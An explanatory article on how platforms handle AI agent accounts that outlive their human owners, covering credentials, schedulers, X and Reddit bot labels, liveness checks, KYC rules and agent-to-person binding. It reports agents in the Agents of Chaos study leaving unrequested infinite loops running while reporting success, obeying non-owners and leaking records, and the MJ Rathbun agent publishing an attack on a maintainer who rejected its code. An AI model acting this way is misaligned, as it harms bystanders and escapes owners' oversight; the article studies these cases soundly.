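# Platform controls on AI agent accounts with no active human owner

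## Agent accounts and how they outlast their owners

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions over time, such as posting, paying or running code, without a person approving each step. It needs an account with the company that supplies the model, usually another with a company that rents out computers, and whatever else its job requires, such as a profile on the code-hosting site GitHub, an email address, a payment card or a balance at a crypto exchange. An agent account is one whose day-to-day actions come from an agent. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent running and can change or stop it. The owner of record is whoever the platform lists as answerable for the account. At first, the operator and the owner of record are normally the same.

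An agent account can outlast its owner's involvement because people die, change jobs, lose passwords and get bored while the software keeps running. Unlike a neglected website, which mostly sits idle until the hosting bill goes unpaid, a neglected agent keeps answering messages, submitting code and spending money under a name that strangers assume someone is responsible for. Such an agent is abandoned if it has no active owner, meaning someone who still checks on it and would respond to a notice from the platform.

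Platforms have several controls that might catch an abandoned agent: labels for automated accounts, identity checks, spending caps, rules about dormant accounts, requests that owners confirm they still want the agent, and shutdown. How well each works depends on what the platform can see, which is less than one might expect.

### The parts of an agent account

An agent account has four parts: an identity record, credentials, a source of money and permissions.

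The identity record is the information a platform holds about who is responsible for an account, and it can contain little. GitHub's terms that took effect on 27 April 2026 bar bots from registering themselves but allow a "machine account", which an individual human sets up by accepting the terms, giving a valid email address and taking responsibility for what the machine does. A real name is optional unless the person signs for a legal entity or chooses a paid plan. Several people may direct the machine, but one owner remains responsible for it. For a free account, the platform may have only one email address for reaching that owner.

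Software acts as an account by using a secret credential, such as a password, an API key (a long string that a program sends with each request) or, for a crypto wallet, a private key. A working credential proves only that the sender has the secret, not who the sender is or whether the person who created it is still alive. Credentials and identity records can also end at different times. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's access, which ends its active session, from removing its identity. An agent that has only had its access revoked may still have its registration and its trusted links to other systems.

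The money may be a prepaid balance, a card on file or income that the agent earns. Permissions are what the account may do once logged in, such as pushing code to a repository, sending mail, reading a calendar or moving funds. They generally stay as the owner left them.

Each kind of platform sees some of this and misses the rest.

| Platform | Who it thinks is answerable | What it sees of the agent | What it usually misses |
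| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The customer who pays for the API key | Prompts, replies, volume of use | What became of the replies; work that went to rival models |
| Cloud provider | The customer who pays for the machine | That the machine is on, its load and its traffic | What the program is for |
| Social or code platform | A username and an email address | Posts, comments, code and their timing | The agent's instructions, its model, who pays for it |
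| Payment service or exchange | Often a legal name and bank details | Amounts, recipients, timing | The reason for a payment |

An operator can narrow these views further by splitting the work among several model providers. If the operator runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on a home computer, the first two rows are empty.

### What keeps an agent running without its owner

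A language model does nothing between requests. An agent can keep running without its owner only if another program keeps sending it requests, its credentials still work, and its bills are still paid.

A scheduler lets an agent start work without a human. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public description of one in use. In the study, twenty AI researchers had two weeks to probe and break a group of agents built on OpenClaw, a free framework that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, a memory, software tools and a timer. The agents ran around the clock on rented virtual machines, and two mechanisms could start them. A heartbeat prompts the model to work through a checklist file, every 30 minutes by default. A cron job, or scheduled task, runs at times that the owner or the agent has set.

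When a heartbeat finds nothing that needs attention, the model returns a fixed all-clear reply, which OpenClaw suppresses. This sensibly spares the owner 48 messages a day, but it also means the owner gets no regular reminder of an agent that has nothing to report.

OpenClaw's documentation describes the 30-minute check as an automation that the owner can edit, disable or delete, and whose results go to the owner as a direct message. The check runs when the interval has passed and the agent is idle, whether or not the owner is still active. Hermes, a rival framework, is even more persistent. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* states that scheduled jobs survive a restart of the program and that heartbeats then resume automatically, so a reboot doesn't end a job that everyone has forgotten.

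Agents can also leave processes running that nobody specifically asked for. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to write a timestamp into a file and then monitor the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, both infinite loops, and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly listed the problems, including that the processes would be hard to kill later, but left the two existing scripts running.

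In another trial a non-owner told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol along the way, and then shut down their own relay jobs. Flux also set up a job to poll for new messages from Ash indefinitely. (Shapira and colleagues first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days; the web version of the study has the shorter figure.)

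The study shows that ordinary requests can leave permanent processes on a server, and that the agent may report success and move on. If no owner is around to notice the load, the loops run until the machine stops. The study gives no rates, because the researchers were looking for single examples of failure, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice against exposing an agent to many users. The agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to, and before a software upgrade on 10 February the jobs often failed to run.

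GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials that it had found in public repositories in 2022 and that were valid at the time. Four years later, 64% still worked. GitGuardian says teams leave these credentials in place because replacing them risks an outage. The data are the vendor's own and cover all kinds of credentials, most of them unrelated to agents. Still, owners who leave exposed keys in place for years are probably no quicker to replace keys that never leaked.

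How long an agent keeps running also depends on how it is paid for. An agent with a prepaid balance stops when the credit runs out, so $180 at $15 a month lasts one year. A card on file can be charged until it expires, the bank blocks it, or someone notices the charges on a statement and stops them. Agents that fund themselves are a separate problem because their income may never run out.

Some of these supports are essential, and an agent lasts only until the first of those fails. It stops entirely if it loses its machine or access to the only model it can call. If GitHub closes the agent's profile, the agent loses access to GitHub but keeps running elsewhere.

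### How an owner is lost

The most obvious way for an agent account to outlast its owner is for the owner to die. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a fictional technical standard from 2035 that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. Its premise is accurate enough about blockchains today, where keys don't expire when their holder dies and no network rule can distinguish a dead owner's wallet from a living owner's inactive one.

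Hu and Fangting count two further routes as equivalent to death. One is the loss of keys. Here the owner is alive, perhaps frantic, and simply can't get in. On an ordinary platform a support desk can sometimes restore access, which makes this a nuisance. On a blockchain there is no support desk, and an owner without the key has no more control than a stranger. (Some agents hold keys that even the person who deployed them cannot extract, so there was never anything to lose.)

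The other is the dissolved group. Their example is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members govern shared funds by voting on a blockchain, and which can fade away as members stop taking part. A research group at the end of its grant or a volunteer project could dissolve in the same way. Groups are awkward because the owner may not disappear at any single moment, and each member can keep assuming that somebody else is looking after the agent.

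Job changes are probably the best-documented way for agents to outlast their owners, though the sources are interested parties. *Offboarding Humans, Leaving Zombies* (Moynihan, 2026), by an executive at the identity-management company JumpCloud, describes employees who hand back their badges and lose network access while an agent they built keeps working inside the company. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, half of those more than once. Token Security, which sells agent-security software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Some of the discovered agents may have had active owners in other departments, so the 82% doesn't measure abandonment. The decommissioning figure is more informative, because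 without such a process an agent's survival depends on whether a departing employee remembers to mention it. The company remains an owner of record and can in principle assign the agent to someone else.

Loss of interest may well be the most common reason owners abandon agent accounts, and it is certainly the hardest to put a date on. A hobbyist sets up an agent over a weekend, watches it closely for two weeks, glances at it for two months and then stops. No official record marks the change. The hobbyist might answer a notice in month three but delete the same notice unread in month ten. Even someone who knew all the facts could therefore struggle to tell a relaxed owner from an absent one.

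None of these losses automatically alerts the platform. A relative or employer may report one, or a payment may fail, but otherwise the platform's records don't change. The agent is often better placed to notice, since it expects messages from its owner. In NDTV's *I Love You* (2026), an anonymous X user who describes themselves as an AI researcher recounts going to bed ill without telling the two OpenClaw agents on their laptop. Over six hours, by the user's account, each agent sent more than 60 messages, and the two searched the laptop for the owner's address and looked for ways to contact emergency services. The evidence is a set of posts and screenshots, so it deserves little weight, but it does show a problem with treating silence as a warning sign, since the owner was asleep.

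### Four states of an agent account

An agent account can be in one of four states. An attended agent has an owner who follows what it does and steps in when needed. An agent that is unattended by design runs without supervision, which is why many people have one, but its owner can still be reached. An abandoned and running agent keeps acting with no active owner. An abandoned and idle agent has stopped because its balance ran out or its machine failed, but its accounts still exist and may still hold their permissions.

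An idle agent can become active again. Hu and Fangting point out that a blockchain agent that cannot pay for its next transaction is only frozen, and that anyone can restart it by sending it money, even decades later. On conventional platforms, a stranger who finds a key that still works can similarly restart an idle agent.

Platforms have trouble telling an unattended agent from an abandoned one. Suppose two agents each post a daily summary of rainfall data. A hydrologist set up the first one two years ago, is pleased with it and hasn't looked at it since spring. The owner of the second died in the spring. In November, the logs of both look alike on every platform. Each agent sends a request at seven every morning with its usual API key and posts ten minutes later, and its prepaid balance shrinks by the usual amount. The only difference is that the hydrologist would reply if a platform wrote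 to both owners, and the platform can't discover that by watching the accounts more closely.

When a platform emails an account's owner to ask whether they are still there, the agent may be the one reading the mail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes agents that had their own email accounts, answered routine messages themselves, and passed only odd or suspicious ones to their owners. If the address in the platform's identity record belongs to such a mailbox, the agent could answer the notice itself.

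An agent's state matters little until somebody needs to overrule it. During the same study, a researcher confronted Ash over a real breach of privacy and kept rejecting its apologies until it agreed to leave the Discord chat server where it worked. Shapira and colleagues recount that Ash had spent over an hour committing to go when a single message from its owner told it that the server was its own. Ash agreed at once to stay. An abandoned agent has no owner to reverse this kind of manipulation.

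When an agent does something strange, outsiders find it harder to determine why than to determine whether its owner is present. Activity is ambiguous when they cannot assign it to one cause. The operator may have wanted it, or may have neglected the agent, for instance by leaving old instructions in place for a situation that nobody foresaw. Someone may have hijacked the agent. The agent may also be pursuing aims of its own. OpenClaw agents can edit the files that hold their instructions, so the goals they act on can move away from anything a person wrote.

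Hijacking in particular leaves few traces, because it doesn't require a stolen password. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested carried out most requests from people who did not own them. One agent gave a file of 124 email records to a researcher who had pleaded that time was running out. The platform would have seen the agent's usual account, credentials and machine.

How ambiguous an agent's action is depends on what the observer can see. A model provider with access to the prompts may be able to settle a question that GitHub cannot, and an operator with the agent's full logs can often do better than either. When an agent no longer has an active owner, the person most likely to be able to explain its actions is therefore unavailable.

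### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-known example of ambiguous activity dates from February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun (GitHub username crabby-rathbun) offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, gives the fullest record in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts he wrote as events unfolded. He closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions and he had written up this task as an easy first job for beginners.

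The agent answered with a link to its blog, where it had published an attack of about 1,100 words on the maintainer. It had researched him, got some facts wrong, and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote on GitHub. An apology post followed, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Willison (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a 12 February blog entry named after the maintainer's post, that it was unclear whether the owner was paying attention. He also noted doubts about how autonomous the agent was, since prompting a bot to behave like this is trivial.

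Nobody claimed the agent. With help from a reader, Shambaugh compiled its GitHub activity and found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The pattern surely rules out one person typing everything by hand, but someone could still have given an instruction at the start or partway through and let the software do the rest. Shambaugh said it remained unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

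The agent's own statements did not help either. In a GitHub comment, it said its operator had told it after the incident to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. It also said it had deployed itself. The maintainer thought the comment was confused and advised against relying much on it.

Shambaugh then asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone who came forward could stay anonymous but had to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The test is reasonable and probably the only one available to an outsider, but it proves only control of an account, which the agent also had.

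By the time the operator came forward, anonymously, the agent had run for six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of reach. The operator switched among models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent had instructions to schedule reminders for almost everything, including checking mentions, finding repositories, writing code, and responding to comments. It also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work without receiving messages.

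The operator supervised the agent only through replies five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and, by this account, said nothing else.

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. It also contained an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learned who it was. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down was added or who wrote it, and so didn't know which of the agent's aims came from a human.

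After a statement from someone claiming to be the operator, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an AI. If the agent acted without direction, he could not decide whether the operator had written its combative personality and then neglected it, or the agent had edited the personality into that shape itself. The statement was anonymous, and Shambaugh could not verify who wrote it and allowed that it might be invented. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he had spent more time on the evidence than any other outsider. His list doesn't include hijacking, though a reader commenting under his post reported many attempts to plant hostile instructions where the agent would read them.

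The operator existed throughout, received messages from the agent, answered some of them and could have switched it off on any of those six days, so this was not a proven abandonment. But nobody could find the operator, and outsiders had trouble telling whether the agent had an owner at all. Shambaugh took the fact that the attack stayed online after the apology as a sign that no operator was present. If the statement is true, the operator knew about the reaction and let things continue. If the operator had died on the Tuesday evening, the scheduled jobs would still have run, and the GitHub record of the next 59 hours might have looked much the same.

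The maintainer asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. By the time he published the operator's statement, crabby-rathbun was no longer active on the site.

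## Labels for automated accounts and tests for undeclared ones

Social platforms deal with agent accounts by asking whoever runs an automated account to label it publicly, and by looking for automated accounts that have no label. X (formerly Twitter) and the discussion site Reddit both tightened their rules in 2026, as tools like OpenClaw made it easy to run an agent from a home computer. Both now sometimes ask a suspicious account to prove that a human is behind it.

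Some of these controls would stop an abandoned agent, though neither company built them to find missing owners. Much depends on whether the owner labelled the account before disappearing.

### How X's label works

On X, the bot's manager turns on the label. X tells developers to open the bot's account settings and choose "Your account", then "Automation", then "Managing account". The manager selects the X account that runs the bot, enters a password and gets a confirmation that the label is in place. *Apps*, a page in X's developer documentation, gives shorter instructions that end with linking the managing account.

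X's automated account label appears under the bot's name and handle, and sometimes on its posts. X's *About automated account labels* explains that switching on the label also links the bot to its manager's account, so everyone can see who manages it. The manager can remove the label later from the same settings menu.

The label grew out of research on trust. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* reported that people found content more trustworthy when they knew more about who was sharing it, starting with whether the account was human. At first the label was optional. A Twitter spokesperson quoted in Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots* (2022) said the company would not audit accounts that adopted it and would rely on users to report any that broke the rules. Neowin reported this exemption in *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it*.

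The label is now compulsory for bots that use X's API, the official interface through which programs read and post. X also requires the bot's bio to say that it is a bot and name its operator, for example "Bot by @yourcompany". The operator must link the bot to a human-managed account "for accountability and contact purposes". A properly declared bot therefore has its owner's name in two places, but the bio is free text and both entries change only when someone edits them.

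X may also audit developers up to once a year, and they must provide reasonable access and documentation. An audit would probably expose an absent owner, because nobody would be there to provide them, but X doesn't have to audit anyone.

### What X still permits

X's *Automation rules*, which the company updated in April 2026, leave plenty of room for a declared bot. Together with the developer rules, they come to roughly this:

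| Action | What an automated account may do on X |
| --- | --- |
| Post | Share information, entertainment or novelties, such as weather, news or earthquake alerts; no near-identical posts across accounts, no automated posts about trending topics |
| Reply | Answer people who have engaged with it or asked for contact, once per interaction, with an easy way to opt out |
| Reply with AI-generated text | The same, but only with X's explicit written approval in advance |
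| Send direct messages | Write to people who wrote first or clearly asked for messages, with an easy way to opt out |
| Repost | Yes, but not in bulk |
| Like | Never |
| Follow | Not in bulk or indiscriminately |

The approval rule for AI replies is the most demanding of these, because someone at X has to agree before the bot may operate. But the rules require approval only once and set no expiry date. The closest thing to a continuing duty is an instruction to developers to make sure their application performs well and to confirm that this "remains the case over time". A bot could therefore still have permission to reply months after its owner died.

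X also requires automated accounts to use its API. It may permanently suspend an account that automates the website instead, for example with a script that clicks through pages. Agents built on frameworks like OpenClaw can control a browser, which makes it tempting to bypass the API. The difference matters to X because every action through the API comes from a developer's registered app, whereas a scripted browser looks like a human user.

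Some agents have no account of their own to label. NDTV Profit's *Grok Bot Wants To Be In Your Chats, Contracts, And Shopping Cart* (2026) reported in October that users could connect the assistant Grok Bot to their own X accounts and ask it to work across their direct messages. A label meant for whole accounts doesn't really describe an account that a human owner shares with an agent.

### X's search for undeclared bots

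In February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced more detection of automation and spam. "If a human is not tapping on the screen," he wrote, X would likely suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting. He was targeting automation outside the API, though his wording would cover every bot on the site, including those that post weather reports. Mint's *Days after AI Spam warning, X rolls out automation detection measures* also quotes him as saying that X wanted to support legitimate agents but needed time to do it properly, and that developers could meanwhile "use the official API all you want".

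That kind of automation is hard to detect. Mint points out that an OpenClaw agent runs on its user's own machine, so its traffic comes from an ordinary internet address. Social Media Today thought X might be unable to stop bots as AI tools make them more lifelike. X's filters also seem to block real people. In May, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from users whom X had stopped from posting or replying because their requests looked automated. These are anecdotes from Reddit and X, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that X can't suspend every account that behaves like software without also suspending some people.

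In July, Bier announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that were automating replies with chatbots, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The stated reason was that X exists to provide "an authentic pulse on humanity", and using AI to engage with people without a human in the loop went against that. Fernandez (2026), in *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*, collected more of Bier's posts. Most of the accounts were pushing thought-leadership material about AI to build a following and attract paid promotion, some used X's own Grok to write the replies, and one operator had changed methods 40 times in six months.

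The 42,000 suspensions are a small share of X's total. At the rate the company gave British MPs, reported in de Wolfe's *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts*, X suspends that many accounts in about half an hour. The sweep is also poor evidence about abandoned agents, because someone who rewrites a bot 40 times in six months is a very active owner. An abandoned reply bot should be easier to catch, since no person would adjust it after each countermeasure, although a capable agent might make some of the adjustments itself.

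X's liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present at that moment, followed in October. According to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026), when X's systems detect activity that suggests a bot, X requires the user to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint scans. X plans to add an option to wave a hand at the camera. X's help page, as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), describes the trigger as "unusual or automated-looking activity", which gives the company a lot of discretion.

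X already had weaker tests. Under its *Authenticity* (2025) policy, X may lock an account with suspicious levels of activity until the user supplies more information, such as a phone number, or solves a puzzle. *Ukraine can't bomb all the bad posts away*, an issue of the internet-culture newsletter Garbage Day, notes that autonomous AI can now consistently beat such puzzles, which explains the interest in checking faces and hands. Garbage Day dated X's liveness page to 8 October from the page's source code and found evidence that X had used the checks before announcing them. It could not establish how well the checks work because X has restricted most of its public data.

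### Reddit's approach

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out the company's policy on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) counted four measures, including a label for permitted automation, continued removal of spam, and human verification for selected accounts. Reddit had a particular reason to care because University of Zurich researchers had used undisclosed AI profiles there in 2025 to test their influence on controversial topics. According to Global Dating Insights, many users were upset when they found out.

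Since 31 March, Reddit has shown labels on the profiles of automated accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), apps built on Reddit's own Developer Platform are labelled "Developer Platform App", while other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or developers have registered are labelled "App". Social Media Today quotes Huffman as saying that anyone who sees the label knows they are dealing with a machine. The label shows the type of account but, unlike X's label, does not link to a manager.

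9to5Mac reported that Reddit requires the user behind an automated account to disclose it as a bot, but Reddit can also identify such accounts itself. When it launched the policy, it notified accounts that it had already identified as apps and asked developers to register theirs, partly so that it would know how best to contact them. A bot could therefore get a label after its owner has abandoned it, even if no one registers it. The notification might reach only the agent, as might an email to the owner.

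Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, often before users come across them. The figure does not show how many of these were AI agents, let alone abandoned ones.

The human check applies to accounts whose behaviour looks automated, for example in how fast they post. Biometric Update quotes Reddit as saying that this will be rare and "is not sitewide human verification". Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that Reddit is relying for now on methods built into the user's own device. These include Face ID and passkeys, which are login credentials that a device stores and the user unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Reddit is also considering outside services that check biometrics or government ID. An account that fails may face restrictions.

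### Bots with no login

Owners can't leave the label off X's newer bot accounts. X launched these accounts in August, presenting them as a way for brands to build automated agents that answer customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). X describes such a bot as a real account with a handle and a display name but no password or login. It belongs to a developer's project and can act only with a token, a secret string similar to an API key. Its profile carries the label "Automated by @owner", which points to the X account that owns the developer's app.

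X allows each project one of these bots by default. The bot's token can permit it to read posts, read and send direct messages, and handle media, but not to publish posts. The developer can revoke the token at any time, which stops the bot but leaves the account in place. A new token lets the bot run again.

X's *Create a bot* also shows an expiry time for each token. Expiry would stop an abandoned agent if only a person could renew the token, but a request for a new one needs just the app's own credential, with no user logged in. An agent or script that holds this credential can therefore renew the bot's token for as long as the credential works. Owners could prevent this by keeping the credential away from the agent and renewing each token by hand, so that the bot would stop when its last token expired. Few developers are likely to do so, because automatic renewal is the obvious way to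 keep a customer-service bot online when no staff are working.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026.

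A customer-service bot plainly falls under the duty to inform, and the text an agent posts falls under the duty to mark. Article 50 doesn't mention actions, so it is less clear whether it applies when an agent likes a post, shares it or pays for something. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a research summary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI before the August date, argues that the article likely covers web requests and browser actions too, because actions plausibly count as outputs of an AI system and labelling them would help people tell machine activity from real human opinion. Labelling is feasible because the metadata of each request could carry the label. The summary still treats the article's coverage of actions as unsettled, and it proposes wording for a voluntary code of practice to clarify it.

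So Article 50 requires labels on much of what an agent writes, and perhaps on what it does. The argument that it applies to actions seems reasonable, but it is one author's interpretation, and a rule's purpose doesn't always determine what its wording covers.

The summary also argues that labels must be verifiable, so that anyone can check who created a label and whether someone has tampered with it. Verification would make it harder for a hijacker to forge or alter a label, but it would do little about a missing owner, since an authentic label may come from a developer who left years ago. Article 50 also doesn't require a label to name a responsible person. Its duties on people who use AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist's agent can fall outside them even while the hobbyist is monitoring it closely.

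### What a label shows after the owner has gone

Suppose the two rainfall agents described earlier both post on X with correct labels, which show visitors that each account is automated and who manages it. The living hydrologist's agent and the dead owner's agent have labels that look the same, because each records who managed the bot when someone last set the label. Under X's instructions, the manager enters a password once, at set-up, and has no later step to confirm anything.

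A visitor could click through to the managing account and see when it last posted. This check is worth doing, and most platforms offer outsiders less. But it is weak evidence of whether a human owner is active, since many living people hardly ever post, and an agent could also be posting from the managing account, even though X requires a human to run it.

Even a stale label can help with an investigation. In the MJ Rathbun case, everybody already knew that the agent was software, but they didn't know its operator's name. A linked account would have given the maintainer someone to write to, or at least a person whose colleagues or relatives might know what had happened. But the label can't resolve ambiguous activity, because an agent keeps its label even after someone hijacks it or it rewrites its own instructions.

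The link may be more useful to X than to visitors. X's rules allow it to suspend accounts associated with automation that breaks the rules, and Bier threatened to do this in February. Someone who has lost interest in a bot may still use X every day. They might ignore an email about the bot for months, but they would certainly notice if X suspended their personal account. This is a crude and potentially unfair way to reach an owner, since X lets one user run up to ten accounts for different purposes, and one neglected bot could get several of the others suspended. It also works only if the owner is alive and the bot has broken a rule, which a rainfall bot may never do.

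### Who has to pass a liveness check

A liveness check comes closer to testing for an active owner, because someone has to respond to it. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines the technique as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person physically present at the sensor, rather than to something like a photograph. The check does not identify that person, which Reddit treats as an advantage. Reddit aims to confirm that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is". A thief or a colleague who inherited the login might therefore pass.

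When a platform checks an undeclared agent, a reachable owner can pass by looking into a camera for a few seconds, and the agent carries on even though it may be breaking the platform's rules. If the owner has gone, nobody responds and the account may face restrictions. The check can therefore distinguish an unattended agent from an abandoned one, though this is largely a side effect. The result is the reverse of what the platform wants, because a bot with an active spammer behind it passes.

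X and Reddit send checks in response to suspicious behaviour, not after a set period, so an abandoned agent that posts at a modest pace may never receive one. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the owner may be dead, on holiday, or unwilling to give X a video of their face.

Reddit may require verification from accounts that it suspects of automation and that lack the App label, according to Global Dating Insights, so a properly labelled bot should not normally face a check. X's position is less clear, because the sentence that MediaPost quotes makes no exception for labelled accounts. If looking automated were enough to trigger a check, X would have to test the managers of thousands of permitted weather and news bots. It seems more likely that X exempts labelled accounts or needs some further reason to suspect them. The newer bots with no login could hardly take the test themselves,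 so X would have to send it to the owner's account.

If both platforms exempt labelled bots from liveness checks, those checks will not stop a labelled agent whose owner has died, although an unlabelled agent in the same position might fail its first check.

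## Identity checks on the person answerable for an agent

A liveness check can show that somebody is there without showing who it is. In an identity check, a platform collects a name, and perhaps a passport, so that it can hold someone to account for what an agent does. "Verifying" an agent's owner can mean any of three things, though companies often talk about it as a single step.

A customer check, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, establishes who is opening an account. A binding connects a particular agent to a verified person, so that a platform can trace the agent back to them. Proof of authorisation shows that the person allowed a particular action, such as spending $400 on a flight to Lisbon. Each can exist without the others. An exchange may have a trader's passport on file without knowing that an agent places the trades, and an agent bound to a verified person may still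 book a flight that the person did not authorise.

A platform worried about abandoned agents also needs to know whether the owner is still active. It can learn almost nothing about this from a customer check, but it can learn quite a lot from a binding or a proof of authorisation if the owner has to renew it often.

### What platforms ask of new customers

Money makes the biggest difference. Anti-money-laundering laws generally require payment firms and the larger crypto exchanges to identify their customers, while cloud providers and social platforms mostly choose their own checks. Details vary by country and company, but common practice looks roughly like this:

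| Platform | What it usually asks for at the start | What usually makes it ask again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crypto exchange that holds customers' funds | Legal name, date of birth, address, identity document | Large or unusual transfers, expired documents |
| Payment service | Legal name and bank details, often an identity document | Large or unusual payments, changed details |
| Cloud provider | Email address and payment card | Failed payments, suspected abuse |
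| Social or code platform | Email address or phone number | Suspicious behaviour |

X requires automated accounts to link to a human-managed account, and GitHub requires a human to accept responsibility for a machine account, but neither generally requires a verified legal name. A crypto wallet requires no identity check if the agent holds the keys itself.

The company that knows most about an agent's owner often can't stop the agent. An exchange that holds the owner's passport scan can freeze a balance, but the agent keeps running on a rented cloud server whose provider may have only an email address and a card number. The exchange would not normally share the scan with the cloud provider, and privacy law may well forbid it.

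### The US proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed rules that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or maintain accounts. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the rules would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services and that similar checks already exist in other industries. A summary by the law firm Fenwick, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, compared the plan to financial regulation and noted that the government would review providers' internal compliance measures.

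The department wanted to keep foreign hackers off American machines and to learn who was training large AI models on them. Its aims had nothing to do with absent owners.

Critics doubted that the checks would work even for their stated purpose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence of the threat, nearly a decade after first declaring a national emergency over it. The foundation also worried that foreign customers would see the checks as American government interference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that cloud providers outside the United States don't fall under the bureau's jurisdiction, so a malicious customer could rent from one of them. It recommended agreeing on common requirements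 with allies.

The proposal seems to have stalled, as the Department of Commerce has apparently neither finalised nor formally withdrawn it. The consultation's close on 29 April 2024 is the last event in the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

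A newer American rule requires some checks on who uses rented computers, but at a much larger scale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a November export-control rule that makes suppliers ask whether a data centre's customers come from China or certain other countries. The rule's main licence requirement applies above a threshold equivalent to several hundred top-end AI chips. This is a change of policy, since the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But an OpenClaw agent that calls a model over the internet can run on a very small virtual machine, which will not require an export licence.

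The 2024 proposal would have required providers to ask existing foreign customers for documents. If it had become law, this one-time check might have revealed some absent owners, because some customers would never have replied. An owner who passed the check and later died would still have appeared verified, and an American hobbyist would not have been checked.

### Binding an agent to a person

A binding requires more machinery than a customer check, because the platform must recognise both the person and the agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, set out a complete design, in which a woman called Alice owns a trading agent. It works like this:

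1. Alice logs in through an identity system that she already uses, for example with a fingerprint on her phone. The design relies on that system to know who she is, so a weak login makes for a weak binding.
2. The agent gets its own identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys. A public registry, normally a blockchain, stores the identifier and the public key, and the agent keeps the private key.
3. Alice signs a delegation credential, a tamper-proof digital document containing her identifier, the agent's identifier, what the agent may do, and when the permission starts and ends. In the example, the agent may make trades of up to $50,000.
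4. When the agent wants to trade, the platform sends it a fresh message to sign. A correct signature proves that it holds the private key for the identifier in the credential.
5. The platform checks that Alice owns the agent, that the credential covers this kind of trade, that today falls between the two dates, and that nobody has revoked the permission.
6. The permission ends on its end date, or earlier if Alice revokes it.

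Ramil and colleagues write the test in step 5 as a formula. For an owner u, an agent a, a permission p and a time t:

Authorized(u, a, p, t) ⇔ (u, a) ∈ Own ∧ ∃ t₁, t₂ [(u, a, p, t₁, t₂) ∈ Del ∧ t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂] ∧ ¬Revoked(u, a, p, t)

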